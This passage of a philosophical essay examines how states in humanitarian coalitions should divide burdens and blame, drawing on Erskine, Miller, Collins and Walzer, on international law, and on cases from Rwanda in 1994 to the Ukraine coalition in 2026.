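Now suppose the middle state sold the militia its rifles after other governments had warned it not to. Most people would think it owes more. Tadros (2020) writes in *Distributing Responsibility* that many people believe a person's responsibility for a harm affects how much it is fair to make them bear. One way to apply this view is to assign part of the burden by fault and the rest by capacity. If the states assign a quarter by fault, the middle state supplies 5,000 soldiers on that basis. The states then divide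 the remaining 15,000 by capacity into 7,500, 5,000 and 2,500, which brings the middle state's total to 10,000.

| | Large state | Middle state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers it could field | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share if all send equal numbers | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| Share by capacity | 10,000 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| Share if the middle state is at fault (a quarter of the burden for fault) | 7,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
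| Share by capacity if the small state defaults | 12,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

No philosophical principle makes a quarter the correct figure, so the governments would have to bargain over it, and the middle state would deny that it was at fault. Dividing the whole burden by fault would not work either, because the middle state would have to send every soldier it has, and the population would face a single foreign army, sent by the country that armed its attackers.

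It may be better for the middle state to send nobody. The other two could supply the force, 15,000 from the large state and 5,000 from the small one. Each would then send twice its share, and the middle state could pay for the excess. If a soldier costs $100,000 a year to field, the middle state would owe $1 billion a year, $750 million to the large state and $250 million to the small one.

Money does not fully make up for the difference in risk. If one soldier in every thousand dies, the force of 20,000 loses twenty people, none of them from the country that supplied the rifles. The middle state could reduce the unfairness by taking on dangerous work that does not need the population's trust, such as clearing mines at sea.

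The middle state might also be too poor to pay. Collins argues for "source-tracking", in which the costs of a state's duties are divided according to the reasons for those duties, and other grounds, such as capacity or benefit, can be used to cover a shortfall. If we apply her idea between states, the middle state pays what it can because it was at fault, and the others cover the rest because they are able to. If it can find only $600 million, the large and small states split the missing $400 million by capacity, paying $300 million and $100 million respectively.

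### When the smallest state stays at home

Under the simple division by capacity, the small state might refuse, without good reason, to send its share. The rescue still needs 20,000 soldiers. If the other two states cover its share in proportion to their capacity, the large state sends 12,000 and the middle state 8,000, an increase of a fifth for each. Philosophers disagree about whether they have a duty to send the extra soldiers.

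The case against is that each state owes only its fair share and has done its duty once it sends that share. The 3,333 missing soldiers were the small state's duty, and its laziness can't make them anyone else's. Miller gives this view some support. He thinks states may legitimately refuse a mission when the burdens are too great, either absolutely or "in relation to those being borne by others".

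The case for taking up the slack is that the victims need 20,000 soldiers even if some members default. Schulz quotes Schwenkenbecher, who says that you may cut your own contribution to a farewell present if your colleagues give less than their share, but that it seems much less acceptable to refuse an unfair share when someone may die as a result.

Schwenkenbecher's point seems stronger here. The large and middle states have a complaint against the small state for defaulting, but the people under attack have done nothing to deserve the consequences, and they would suffer them if the two governments refused to send the extra soldiers. The extra demand is also modest, since each state would commit 40 per cent of its available troops instead of 33.

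It matters how much extra the states have to do. If the large state defaults instead, the other two must send 13,333 and 6,667, which is double their original shares and two thirds of everything they have. They might reasonably refuse because of the size of the burden, which would be the same if the large state had a perfect excuse, such as an invasion of its own territory. On this view, unfairness alone does not justify leaving people to die, though it does justify anger and a demand that the defaulting state pay compensation.

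The duty to take up slack also ends when extra effort would achieve nothing. Aas imagines a tow-truck company whose owner has not provided anywhere to put the cars. The driver has no duty to hitch up a car he cannot deliver. Similarly, if the small and middle states both stay at home, the large state can't make up the difference, because the population would resist an army from one country. The large state should still be ready to act and keep asking the others to join.

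Incentives are a serious worry. Miller notes that each state has reason to minimise its contribution or, better still, stay out altogether. If the small state expects the others to cover for it, it loses nothing by defaulting, and the middle state may try the same next time. The large state could discourage this by announcing that it will never send more than 10,000. But if another state defaults anyway, the large state must either break its word or let people die.

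Charging the defaulter afterwards is a better deterrent. The small state avoided $333 million of costs, and owes $200 million of that to the large state and $133 million to the middle one. No court would order it to pay, so the other two would have to use whatever influence they have. They could also carry the debt over and ask more of the small state in the next crisis, if there is one and the same states are in a position to help.

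### How much a state may refuse to pay

Erskine left open how much sacrifice is too much to demand of a state. Miller goes further towards an answer. He starts with an individual who sees someone drowning. Most people think she must attempt a rescue if it requires little sacrifice, but not if she would face anything like the danger the victim faces. He suggests asking whether the risk is about the same as the risks people run in daily life, such as crossing roads and driving. If it is much greater, she may refuse.

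A state differs from a swimmer attempting a rescue because the person who decides is not the person who may die. Miller discusses Allen Buchanan's proposal that citizens have a natural duty to help everyone gain access to institutions that protect their basic rights, if the burden isn't excessive, and that they can use their state to fulfil it. Miller objects that this treats the citizens as one block. A mission that places almost no burden on a country as a whole can still kill a few of its soldiers.

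Miller is not satisfied with the usual justification for putting soldiers at risk, which is that they volunteered. Some recruits had few other options, and others believed advertisements about adventure and advanced equipment. Even soldiers who consented freely are still citizens, and their government may not expose them to unlimited risk. He finds no clear limit in moral philosophy, so he looks at what democracies do. When no national interest is at stake, he observes, public opinion turns quickly against a mission after a few hundred soldiers have been killed or seriously injured.

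That observation shows what voters will put up with, which may not be what a state owes. Miller defends the voters partly by comparing them with the reluctant swimmer, but a fire brigade might be a better comparison for a professional army. Firefighters accept risks well above those of daily life because rescue is their job and they have training and equipment for it, though nobody expects them to enter a building that is about to collapse. The everyday standard fits conscripts, whom Michael Walzer would keep out of humanitarian missions altogether. The limit should be higher for volunteers, and higher still if their government told them when they enlisted that it might send them on rescues.

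Miller concludes that citizens would be unreasonable to commit themselves in advance to every rescue, and that each state must therefore keep the right to decide case by case. The result is what he calls a protection gap, in which some people can rightly demand protection while everyone who could protect them can rightly refuse.

This limits Erskine's argument, but in fewer cases than it might appear to. A government that may refuse to send infantry usually has no such excuse for refusing to lend aircraft, share intelligence or pay for someone else's troops. Partners also reduce the burden. The large state would commit two thirds of its available force if it went in alone, assuming its population allowed that, but only one third with two partners.

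Miller compares two kinds of river rescue. In one, several swimmers would get in each other's way, so the strongest should go alone. In the other, people form a chain, and once it has begun to form, it is hard to find a good reason not to join. He thinks international rescue is often more like the first, because it needs only a few states, each of which would rather not be chosen, and because states that accept different levels of risk will quarrel about the plan. A coalition that settles its members' shares early would make the situation more like the second and leave fewer governments with a good reason to refuse.

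### Why blame does not divide like work

Schulz uses an example to show that when people share the work of a wrong, their blame does not shrink in proportion. Debbie, an experienced blackmailer who could carry out a plot alone, brings in Emma, and each does half the work. This does not halve Debbie's blame. If it did, anyone planning a crime could become nearly blameless by recruiting enough accomplices.

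Blame depends on what an agent did, what it could have done instead and what it knew, and adding another culprit usually changes none of these. But a government that sees ten others preparing a rescue may reasonably believe that nobody needs its help, and then their number does excuse it, provided it has checked. A passer-by who assumes that somebody else has called an ambulance, and doesn't ask, has no such excuse.

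**No coalition forms.** Suppose the large state offers its 10,000 soldiers and the other two refuse without good reason. Either of them could have prevented all the deaths by joining, since that would have made the rescue possible, so it would be a mistake to say that each is half to blame. The small state owed fewer soldiers, and its failure might be less grave if sending them would have been a heavier burden, but the middle state's refusal doesn't reduce its blame.

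The large state is not to blame if its offer was sincere. Aas illustrates this with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Suppose that only they could remove him, that no guard could do it alone, and that they couldn't safely discuss it. Each has some reason to think the others are decent men who would help, but isn't sure enough to risk a horrible death by acting first. In fact, many of them would lose their nerve. Although all the guards outwardly behaved the same way, those who were ready to act did all that morality required, and those who were not ready failed to do so.

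A government's readiness is easier to see than a guard's, because governments leave behind budgets, military plans and diplomatic messages. Aas also thinks that members must do what they reasonably can to remove obstacles to telling each other they are willing. Two governments that cannot talk because they closed their embassies over a fishing dispute can't excuse themselves simply by saying they had no contact.

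Aas suggests, more leniently, that some of the powers that failed to stop Germany in 1939 may have been unable to do their part because their politics were so dysfunctional. Their inaction would then have been very bad but not wrong. We should accept this excuse only rarely, and not for a state whose parliament voted against a rescue. A state that has no working government for a month is unable to act, though we may still blame it if its leaders caused the paralysis to avoid the decision.

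A coalition's rescue can fail without anyone being to blame, if the plan was sound and the states carried it out properly. If we always blamed the states that tried and not those that stayed away, governments would learn not to take part.

Suppose instead that the three states promise 10,000, 6,667 and 3,333 soldiers, and the middle state sends only 2,667. The force is 4,000 short, the militia overruns a camp and hundreds of people die. The middle state is to blame for breaking its promise. The large state had 20,000 more soldiers available, so if it knew about the shortfall and had time to act, it is also to blame for neither filling the gap nor changing the plan. This doesn't make the middle state's failure any smaller. The small state sent everything it promised, but if its officers knew that 16,000 soldiers could not hold the camp and said nothing, it shares the blame.

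Governments can also cause a failure by hiding the limits they place on their troops. Miller mentions disputes among states that accept different levels of risk. If a state reveals only under fire that its troops are not allowed to leave their base, its partners have already made plans that depend on those troops fighting. That state has done worse than one that sent fewer troops and said so at the start.

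**A coalition does wrong while one member objects.** Suppose the large state proposes to bomb a power station that supplies a hospital. The small state objects, but the large and middle states go ahead, and patients die. On Erskine's view, membership alone doesn't make the small state complicit, but the state can't claim to be just an onlooker either.

How far a small state's objection to an attack reduces its blame depends on how it objected and what else it did. It should have objected in time, to somebody who could change the decision, and given its reasons. It should have refused to contribute its own aircraft, airfields and intelligence to the attack. It should also have used any influence it had, for example if the coalition needed its port. An objection recorded in the minutes does very little if the state lets the bombers refuel at its airbase, because it is then helping the attack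 while preparing its own defence against blame.

If such attacks continue, the small state may have to leave the coalition. But leaving can be wrong if its soldiers are guarding a road that refugees use to escape, and withdrawing them would leave the refugees to die without stopping the bombing. The small state can then stay with a clear conscience as long as its presence doesn't help the attacks, and it should say publicly what it opposes. If guarding the road also frees the large state's troops for more bombing, the choice is harder, and the small state may deserve sympathy whichever way it decides. Protecting the refugees doesn't excuse it from continuing to object.

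### What the law does with several wrongdoers

Under Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each state responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may not recover more in compensation than the damage it suffered, and a state that pays may be able to claim some of the money back from the others.

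The law is consistent with Schulz's view on this point. A state's responsibility is not reduced when others share it, but compensation, like work, is a fixed amount that the wrongdoers can divide. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed the Pacific island of Nauru to bring a claim against Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island together with New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

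Article 47 does not help much when the members do different things. Suppose one state carelessly supplies the wrong coordinates, a second fails to check them and a third bombs a hospital as a result. There may be three wrongful acts that contribute to one injury. Under the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which a group of scholars led by André Nollkaemper published in 2020, states and international organisations share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided among them. The victim can seek full reparation from one of them, which can then seek contributions from the rest. The Principles are proposals and do not bind states.

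Law and morality differ most clearly on omissions. A state is responsible in law only if it breaches an obligation that binds it, and no general rule obliges states to carry out rescues. Miller thinks there could not be one. Some countries punish people who walk past a drowning child, but a rescue can be so burdensome for a state that the state must keep the right to refuse. So if the three states never form a coalition, they may deserve severe blame without having broken any law.

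Genocide is a partial exception. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. According to the Court, how much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the killers, which depends partly on its distance from the events and its political links with those involved. These factors are close to Miller's capacity, proximity and ties. The Court also ruled out the excuse that one state's efforts would not have been enough, because several states' efforts together might have succeeded. Erskine makes much the same point about coalitions. But the Court awarded no financial compensation for this failure, since nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the massacre. And a state may use only lawful means to prevent genocide, so the duty doesn't permit it to join an unauthorised war.

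An objecting member's legal position also differs from its moral one. A state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is generally responsible for helping if the act would have been unlawful for it too. If the small state knew what the bombers on its runway were going to do, its protest would not remove that responsibility, though a moral judgement can take into account how hard it tried to stop them.

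The law is more helpful on slack, at least as the 2020 Principles describe it. If one wrongdoer refuses to pay, the victim can recover the full amount from another, which then has to seek repayment from the one that refused. People waiting for a rescue have no comparable protection. If the small state stays at home, they can't require the large state to send its 2,000 extra soldiers and seek repayment from the small state later.

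## What do actual coalitions, and failures to form one, show?

Real governments are harder to judge than the three invented states of the previous section, because they act for several reasons at once and nobody can rerun a crisis to see what would have happened without them. Seven cases since 1994 still offer evidence on three claims: that states can do together what none could do alone, that coalitions have no way of deciding as a group, and that nobody answers for them afterwards. The cases are famous rather than representative, and *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* mentions six of them, each in only a line or two as an illustration.

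| Case | Who authorised action | Who led | Who contributed | What happened | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda 1994 | Security Council, but late | Nobody until June, then France | About 2,500 French and 500 African troops | Some 800,000 people died | The UN, Belgium, France, the United States |
| Kosovo 1999 | Not the Council | NATO | Mostly the United States, with European allies | Yugoslav forces withdrew after 78 days of bombing | NATO members |
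| East Timor 1999 | Security Council, with Indonesia's consent | Australia | 22 countries; Australia sent about half of some 11,000 troops | The violence ended and a UN administration took over | Mainly Indonesia's army and its militias |
| Iraq 2003 | No new resolution | United States | Mostly the United States and Britain | The government fell within weeks; years of war followed | American and British leaders |
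| Libya 2011 | Security Council | United States, then NATO | Fewer than half of NATO's members, plus partners such as Qatar | Qaddafi fell; the country later split in civil war | British, French and American leaders |
| Syria 2013 | Nobody | The United States would have | The United States and France were ready | No strikes; Syria surrendered its declared chemical weapons | Syria's government; also Western leaders and parliaments |
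| Ukraine since 2025 | Ukraine would have to request it | Britain and France | 37 members, 11 of them in the planned force | No deployment by early December 2026 | Too early to say |

### Rwanda and Syria, where no coalition acted in time

When the killing in Rwanda began in April 1994, the UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers there under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium then withdrew its contingent and lobbied other governments to end the whole mission, and on 21 April the Security Council cut the force to 270. In May the Council authorised 5,500 troops, but by late July only about 550 had arrived. By then a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, had ended the genocide by winning the war. A French-led force had entered the south-west in late June with the Council's approval. It protected some survivors, but many of the killers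 escaped through its zone into Zaire.

In May the Security Council authorised a force for Rwanda and then waited for governments to supply the troops. From then on the victims lacked willing states, although people usually attribute the failure to a paralysed UN. Collins says states should signal willingness, but Belgium did the opposite by telling other states to leave.

Nobody knows how many lives a timely coalition would have saved. Dallaire believed that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disagreed in 2000. He calculated that the genocide moved so fast that even a large American force, sent once Washington could have known what was happening, would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, roughly a quarter of those he counted as killed. Saving that many people would still have been more than enough to justify an attempt,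 so the disagreement matters less for duty than for blame. If Kuperman's figures are right, no government that waited for clear evidence could have prevented most of the deaths, and the worse failure was to ignore the warnings before April.

The United States, Britain and France prepared air strikes on Syria after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people outside Damascus on 21 August 2013. Russia would have vetoed any Security Council resolution authorising them. On 29 August the House of Commons defeated the British government's motion by 285 votes to 272, although the motion promised a second vote before British forces took part. Two days later President Barack Obama asked Congress for approval, but neither chamber held a full vote. Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons. By mid-2014 Syria had given up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals,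 but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017.

The British vote seems to have influenced Obama, but the United States could still have carried out the strikes alone. The threat of force probably did some good, since Syria gave up weapons it had never admitted to having. But the strikes were meant to punish and deter the use of chemical weapons, not to rescue Syrians, and the war would have gone on. So the episode doesn't show whether a coalition could have protected Syrians from their government, and it is weak evidence that the Commons vote led to the war's later deaths.

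### Four interventions

NATO began bombing in March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. Erskine calls this a coalition built around NATO because some states outside the alliance took part. Yugoslav forces drove out more than 800,000 people, most of them after the bombing started, and nearly all returned when the forces withdrew in June. NATO's supporters say the expulsions were already planned, while its critics say the bombing set them off or at least sped them up. The refugees' return is a clear success, but it is less certain how many people would have fled if NATO had done nothing.

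East Timor has the cleanest record of the seven. After its people voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory. Under diplomatic and financial pressure, Indonesia agreed to admit foreign troops. The Council authorised a force on 15 September, and the first soldiers landed five days later under an Australian general, Peter Cosgrove. The killing soon stopped. But Cosgrove's troops did not have to fight their way in, so East Timor shows what a coalition can do once the government has consented and is much weaker evidence about rescues that a government resists.

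The invasion of Iraq was not a rescue either, though its supporters later defended it as one. The United States and Britain argued that earlier Council resolutions permitted it. They supplied almost all of the ground troops, with small contingents from Australia and Poland, although the White House listed 49 countries as members of the coalition. The list measured political support, and not always accurately. Erskine cites a 2008 study by Scott Althaus and Kalev Leetaru, *Airbrushing History, American Style*, on how the list was manipulated. Costa Rica's president declared support for the United States in 2003, but in 2004 the country's constitutional court ruled that he had acted unlawfully. The government then asked Washington to remove Costa Rica from the list.

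In Libya, Resolution 1973 authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupying force. On 19 March 2011, American, French and British aircraft began attacking Muammar Qaddafi's forces, which were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO took command of the operation on 31 March and ended it in October, after rebels had killed Qaddafi. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had failed to check how real the threat to civilians was, and that a mission to protect them had drifted into regime change. Even if the committee is right about the evidence, Benghazi may still have been in danger, because the coalition stopped the advance before anybody could find out what Qaddafi's troops would have done there.

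### Ukraine since March 2025

The coalition for Ukraine offers a security guarantee to a government that is asking for help against another state's invasion, so it is not a case of rescuing people from their own government. The coalition plans to deter a future war rather than fight in the present one.

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched the coalition in London in March 2025. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny, in *Czym jest Koalicja Chętnych, jaka rysuje się jej przyszłość?*, gives the original number of members as 33. Bulgaria left in July 2026, Moldova and North Macedonia joined, and the French foreign ministry now counts 37. The coalition's leaders cannot pad the membership as easily as the White House could in 2003, because the members meet in public. They met in Paris on 13 July 2026, according to the Prime Minister's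 Office's *Statement of the co-chairs of the Coalition of the Willing* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Co-chair's statement of the Coalition of the Willing* (2026) records another meeting, in Kyiv and by video, on 24 August, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer.

The military plans of the coalition of the willing for Ukraine depend on a ceasefire. In September 2025 Macron announced that 26 countries had promised to contribute. Karlsrud and Reykers (2025), in *Coalition of the Willing for Ukraine*, described the reported commitment as ground, naval and air forces that would help secure Ukraine as soon as the fighting stopped. They considered the force still hypothetical, but warned that if it materialised, its members would be committed for the long term and should plan accordingly.

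Britain and France set up a headquarters to plan for the Multinational Force Ukraine. In July 2025 they announced that the headquarters would be in Paris for a year and then move to London, and that a British general would run a second headquarters in Kyiv once troops deployed. Lieutenant-General Tom Bateman now commands the force.

On 6 January 2026 the members adopted a declaration in Paris. As ECFR's *Peace with teeth* summarises it (ECFR is the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank), it has five parts:

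1. taking part in a mission to monitor the ceasefire;
2. continued support for Ukraine's armed forces;
3. the possible deployment of a multinational force;
4. binding commitments to respond if Russia attacks again;
5. closer defence cooperation.

Only Britain, France and Ukraine signed a further framework on deploying troops. Canada, Spain and Turkey suggested they might send personnel too, and Germany considered placing more of its troops in NATO countries that border Ukraine. The commitments are meant to improve on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain offered Ukraine political assurances when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Those assurances did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014 or invading in 2022.

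In November 2026 the force held its first exercise, mainly in south-eastern Poland, with around 2,800 personnel from 11 countries. France sent 1,100 of them, about two fifths. *European troops from 11 countries hold a drill in Poland*, in The Straits Times, describes two weeks of practice in moving troops and vehicles, joint command, drone defence and trench warfare. Poland handled the logistics and Turkey took part remotely from Istanbul. A French division ran the land part, with a British brigadier as its deputy commander for operations. If deployed, the force would help rebuild Ukraine's army, reassure airlines so that the skies can reopen, and clear mines from the Black Sea. It would not keep the peace or monitor the ceasefire. On 20 November, during the exercise, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. ETV Bharat's *Russian Missiles Land In Poland, As Europe Held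 Military Drills Nearby* (2026) quotes Polish prime minister Donald Tusk, who suspected a deliberate provocation.

The French foreign ministry counts 11 coalition members in the force, fewer than the 26 that promised in 2025 to contribute. That may not mean that 15 states have dropped out, since a contribution could be money, bases or training. Taking part in the exercise also does not commit a state to sending troops. Germany and Poland both took part, but Portal Obronny reports that neither intends to send soldiers to Ukraine.

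The leaders met again in Berlin on 19 November, with American envoys. The *Joint Statement* (German government, 2026) that Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine issued afterwards calls for robust and legally binding guarantees once a ceasefire is in force. Ten months after the Paris declaration, the central promise was still a proposal. The statement lists what the guarantees "could include": long-term military aid, an American-led system to monitor the ceasefire, a European-led force with American support, and a commitment to act against a new attack, "subject to national procedures".

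By early December there was no peace deal for the guarantees to support. The Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026) reports that national security advisers from five European countries met Ukrainian, American, EU and NATO representatives on 4 December, reviewed progress on the guarantees and called on Russia to agree on a date for talks. Russian officials had just said that France and Britain could not take part in negotiations. UNN's *While the Kremlin rejects talks with London and Paris* traces this to a fake transcript of a conversation between the French and British leaders. *Franco-British joint statement lambasts Russia for 'blatant stalling tactics' on peace talks* (Powers, 2026) reports that the two governments called the Russian claims "a new low for the Kremlin".

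It is also unclear what Russia would accept. In November Jared Kushner, one of the American envoys, said that Russia was "comfortable" with guarantees like NATO's. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, ruled out even quasi-membership of NATO for Ukraine. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin had called any foreign troops in Ukraine "legitimate targets".

The members have made a conditional offer, which an earlier section recommended as a way to show real willingness, but its design has a weakness because Russia partly controls whether the condition is met. The force stays at home as long as Russia refuses a ceasefire, and if Russia dislikes the idea of European troops in Ukraine, the plan gives it another reason to refuse. ECFR reports a related complaint from critics who accept the need for postwar guarantees but want measures that also help end the war.

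### Can a coalition do what its members cannot?

Coalitions have often done what their smaller members could not do alone, but it is much harder to find one that did what its strongest member could not. The United States had the aircraft to bomb Yugoslavia and Libya by itself, and it needed few of the 49 countries on its coalition list to defeat Iraq. In Libya in 2011, its European allies ran short of munitions within three months, as Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, complained at the time. France and Britain could not have run that campaign without American weapons and refuelling aircraft. The United States could probably have run it alone, but Obama did not want to.

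The best evidence for the claim concerns contributions other than firepower. In Kosovo, the Americans flew many of their missions from Italian bases. In East Timor, Australia had troops for the landing, but Indonesia had to consent, and it could more easily accept a force with many Asian soldiers and a Thai deputy commander than an Australian army. These cases support Erskine's point that protection takes more than military strength, but the point is hard to prove because no government tried the same operations alone.

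Ukraine could be a better test. Nobody thinks Britain or France could deter Russia alone, and the United States has not offered to send troops, so the question is whether the Europeans can do it together. According to ECFR, critics doubt that Russia would believe European guarantees without American backing, because Europe's armies are smaller, its arms production lags behind Russia's and its decision-making is more complicated. An exercise with 2,800 people can't settle whether they are right. Even if the force deploys and Russia never attacks again, it would be hard to know whether the guarantee worked or Russia had other reasons to stop.

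The coalition's financial contribution is also hard to separate from other aid. The Berlin statement mentions €70 billion in military aid for 2026 and a €90 billion loan, but NATO members pledged the first and the EU is providing the second. Portal Obronny notes that a precise account is difficult because some of the data is secret and much of the aid overlaps with NATO's. The coalition has helped governments coordinate, but most of the aid they give might have reached Ukraine without it.

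### Who decides?

Iraq best fits Erskine's description of a coalition. The United States made the decisions, and other governments chose whether to follow. After Spain elected a new government in 2004, it simply brought its troops home.

Kosovo and Libya are less clear cases because NATO supplied a standing council and a joint command. Under the council's consensus rule, Greece, where most people opposed the bombing of Yugoslavia, could let it go ahead without joining in. A government can apparently accept a group decision that it would not have made itself, which gives some support to Collins. But Gates said in June 2011 that although every ally had voted for the Libya mission, fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third had been willing to strike targets. NATO could approve the mission but could not commit Germany or Poland to fly in it, and in that respect it behaved much like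 a coalition of the willing.

The Ukraine coalition falls between these cases. It has a planning headquarters, a commander and frequent meetings of leaders, so it is much more organised than the group that Erskine describes. It looks like the lasting coalition for which Collins's argument was strongest. But the Berlin statement lets members make the important decisions themselves. The force is to consist of "contributions from willing nations", and the promise to respond to an attack depends on national procedures. An earlier section suggested asking whether a headquarters can give an order over a member's objection and have it carried out. General Bateman's headquarters has had no operation that would test this.

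The coalition may already be an agent for planning but not yet for fighting. If its planners had overlooked an obvious need, such as a way to evacuate the wounded, it would be natural to say that the headquarters had planned badly. If Russia attacked after a ceasefire and nobody responded, the failure would belong to the governments that had promised to respond.

### Who answers afterwards?

Members' own institutions have examined several of these wars, so the claim that nobody answers for a coalition is too strong. Britain's Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion of Iraq before exhausting the peaceful options. A Dutch commission found in 2010 that the invasion had lacked an adequate legal mandate, although the Netherlands had given only political support. Costa Rica's court held its president to account for much less support. Belgium's senate investigated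 Belgian decisions on Rwanda, and a French commission found in 2021 that France bore heavy responsibilities there, though it found no evidence of complicity in the genocide. Each of these bodies judged a single state, as Erskine recommends.

The UN's 1999 independent inquiry into Rwanda was vaguer, blaming the UN system as a whole and its members' lack of political will. The year before, President Bill Clinton had said in Kigali that the international community "must bear its share of responsibility". Neither the inquiry's conclusion nor Clinton's statement identifies which government should have sent troops in April 1994.

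Victims have had a harder time than voters holding coalition members to account. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members separately at the International Court of Justice, and every case failed because the court found it had no jurisdiction. Relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade took 17 European members to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2001 that the case was outside its jurisdiction. Neither court decided whether the bombing was lawful.

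In Libya, the joint command made it hard to find out whom to blame. NATO did not say which country's aircraft had hit which target, so victims' families could not know which government to ask for compensation. Denmark's defence ministry did not acknowledge until 2024 that Danish jets had taken part in air strikes that killed 14 civilians. The states responsible could in principle be identified, but their secrecy protected each of them. Publishing which state flew each mission, at least once the war is over, would solve much of this problem without anyone having to decide whether a coalition is a moral agent.

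Responsibility was clearer in the occupation of Iraq. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers and distinguished them from other states working under them. This did not prevent the disasters that followed, but it made clear to Iraqis which two governments had the legal duties of an occupier. If the Ukraine coalition ever signs its guarantees, the text could make responsibilities similarly clear by listing what each member will do if Russia attacks, and how soon.

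## Would a duty to form coalitions invite abuse or weaken the United Nations?

The main worry about Erskine's view is that if states have a duty to act when the Security Council does not, a government with other motives can claim to be doing its duty. The later defence of the Iraq war as a rescue, which she finds improbable, illustrates this. In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* she accepts that governments have already formed coalitions to get around the UN. Over time, governments that can always improvise a coalition may also neglect the permanent organisations.

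### Cover for other aims

The UN Charter has no exception for humanitarian wars. According to MERIP's *Can Military Intervention Be Humanitarian* (1994), critics think the omission was deliberate, because governments had abused an older customary right to intervene until it was worthless. Advocates reply that humanitarian force is within the spirit of the Charter when the UN approves it, but this argument does not cover a coalition that acts without UN approval.

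After Kosovo, Chandler described in *International Justice* an order in which Yugoslavia and Iraq lost some of their sovereignty while the NATO powers gained a right to intervene at will. Stark (2011) reports that after the intervention in Libya, many developing countries, along with China, Brazil and South Africa, criticised the responsibility to protect as a ruse for regime change.

A duty to form coalitions is easier to abuse than a permission in one respect. A government that claims only a permission still has to explain why it chose to act, while one that claims a duty can say that it had no choice and that any government staying out is failing morally. But other governments can check a claim of duty, because on Erskine's account a state has to show that people face atrocity, that no standing organisation will act, and that a joint effort would help. If it cannot, they have good reasons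 to refuse to join.

Chris Brown's comparison of coalitions to vigilante bands captures the worry about abuse well. In a town with no sheriff, an armed band may be the only protection anyone has, but its members also decide who the criminals are, and nobody can stop them from settling private quarrels. Brown (2001), in *Moral Agency and International Society*, notes that nobody has a legal right to act for international society as a committee acts for a club. He thinks the UN is too underdeveloped for this, and is more interested in the possibility that groups of states authorise themselves. For him, it matters what the members have in common. NATO could claim with some plausibility to represent the wider society in 1999 because its members shared democratic values, while the mixed coalition of 1991 could only restore what had been there before.

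Shared values make a coalition coherent but not impartial. Chandler would presumably say that NATO's unity made it threatening. A varied coalition is harder to misuse because its members have few selfish aims in common, as was true of the United States and Syria in 1990. Variety is therefore a better safeguard against abuse than shared values, though it limits what the members can agree to do.

Michael Walzer (1995) faces the same problem with single states. In *The Politics of Rescue*, he describes the agent of last resort as "anyone near enough and strong enough to stop what needs stopping". His examples are India in East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam in Cambodia from 1978 and Tanzania in Uganda in 1979. He thinks all three interventions were justified, and that the UN might have authorised Tanzania's but not the others. Neighbours understand the local culture, but he admits that they may also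 want to settle old scores or dominate the region. Vietnam, for example, drove out the Khmer Rouge and then stayed for reasons of its own.

Walzer once treated a quick exit as the test of a genuine rescuer. He came to doubt it because, where hatred is widespread or the state has collapsed, the killing may start again as soon as the troops leave. He was even willing to reconsider trusteeships, in which the rescuer governs the country for a time. But if a rescuer might stay for years, as a conqueror might, the length of the stay is no longer one of the few outward signs that distinguish them.

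Acting through many states does not remove the risk of abuse, and Walzer calls multilateralism "no guarantee of anything". Consulting everyone is likely to end in stalemate, and a group of states with a shared selfish interest may still get its way. He would like multilateral authorisation for legitimacy and one state's initiative for effectiveness, but he calls only the initiative essential. He does not want the United States to be the world's policeman, even as a last resort, and thinks it can often do most good by pressing other countries to do their share.

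Other writers put more weight on authorisation. Claude (1966), in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, described the UN as a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval, and Erskine quotes his phrase "custodian of collective legitimacy". The approval is valuable partly because a government cannot award it to itself. If any ten governments could declare their own war a moral duty, such declarations would soon mean little. This is a good reason to ask the Council first but a weaker reason to accept its refusal, because a permanent member may veto a rescue to protect an ally, which is no evidence that the rescue would be wrong.

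*Authorising humanitarian intervention* gives two less familiar reasons to keep the existing procedures. Rebels who expect foreign help may provoke their government into atrocities, and multilateral procedures reduce that temptation. Other states increasingly expect an intervener to have followed those procedures before they help to rebuild the country. The first reason is a difficulty for Erskine, since a duty to rescue is meant to make rescue more likely. But any reliable rescuer would create the same temptation, including a Security Council that always acted. The second reason gives a coalition a practical motive to seek authorisation even when it expects a veto.

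### Can there be a duty to do what the law forbids?

People who argue about vigilante coalitions often fail to distinguish whether a coalition was lawful, whether it was legitimate, and whether its members had a duty to act. A coalition is lawful if it complies with the Charter and other rules that bind its members. It is legitimate if its members had the moral right to take the decision, whether or not most governments believe they had it. Its members had a duty to act if it would have been wrong not to. The answers can differ for the same case, as these judgements show.

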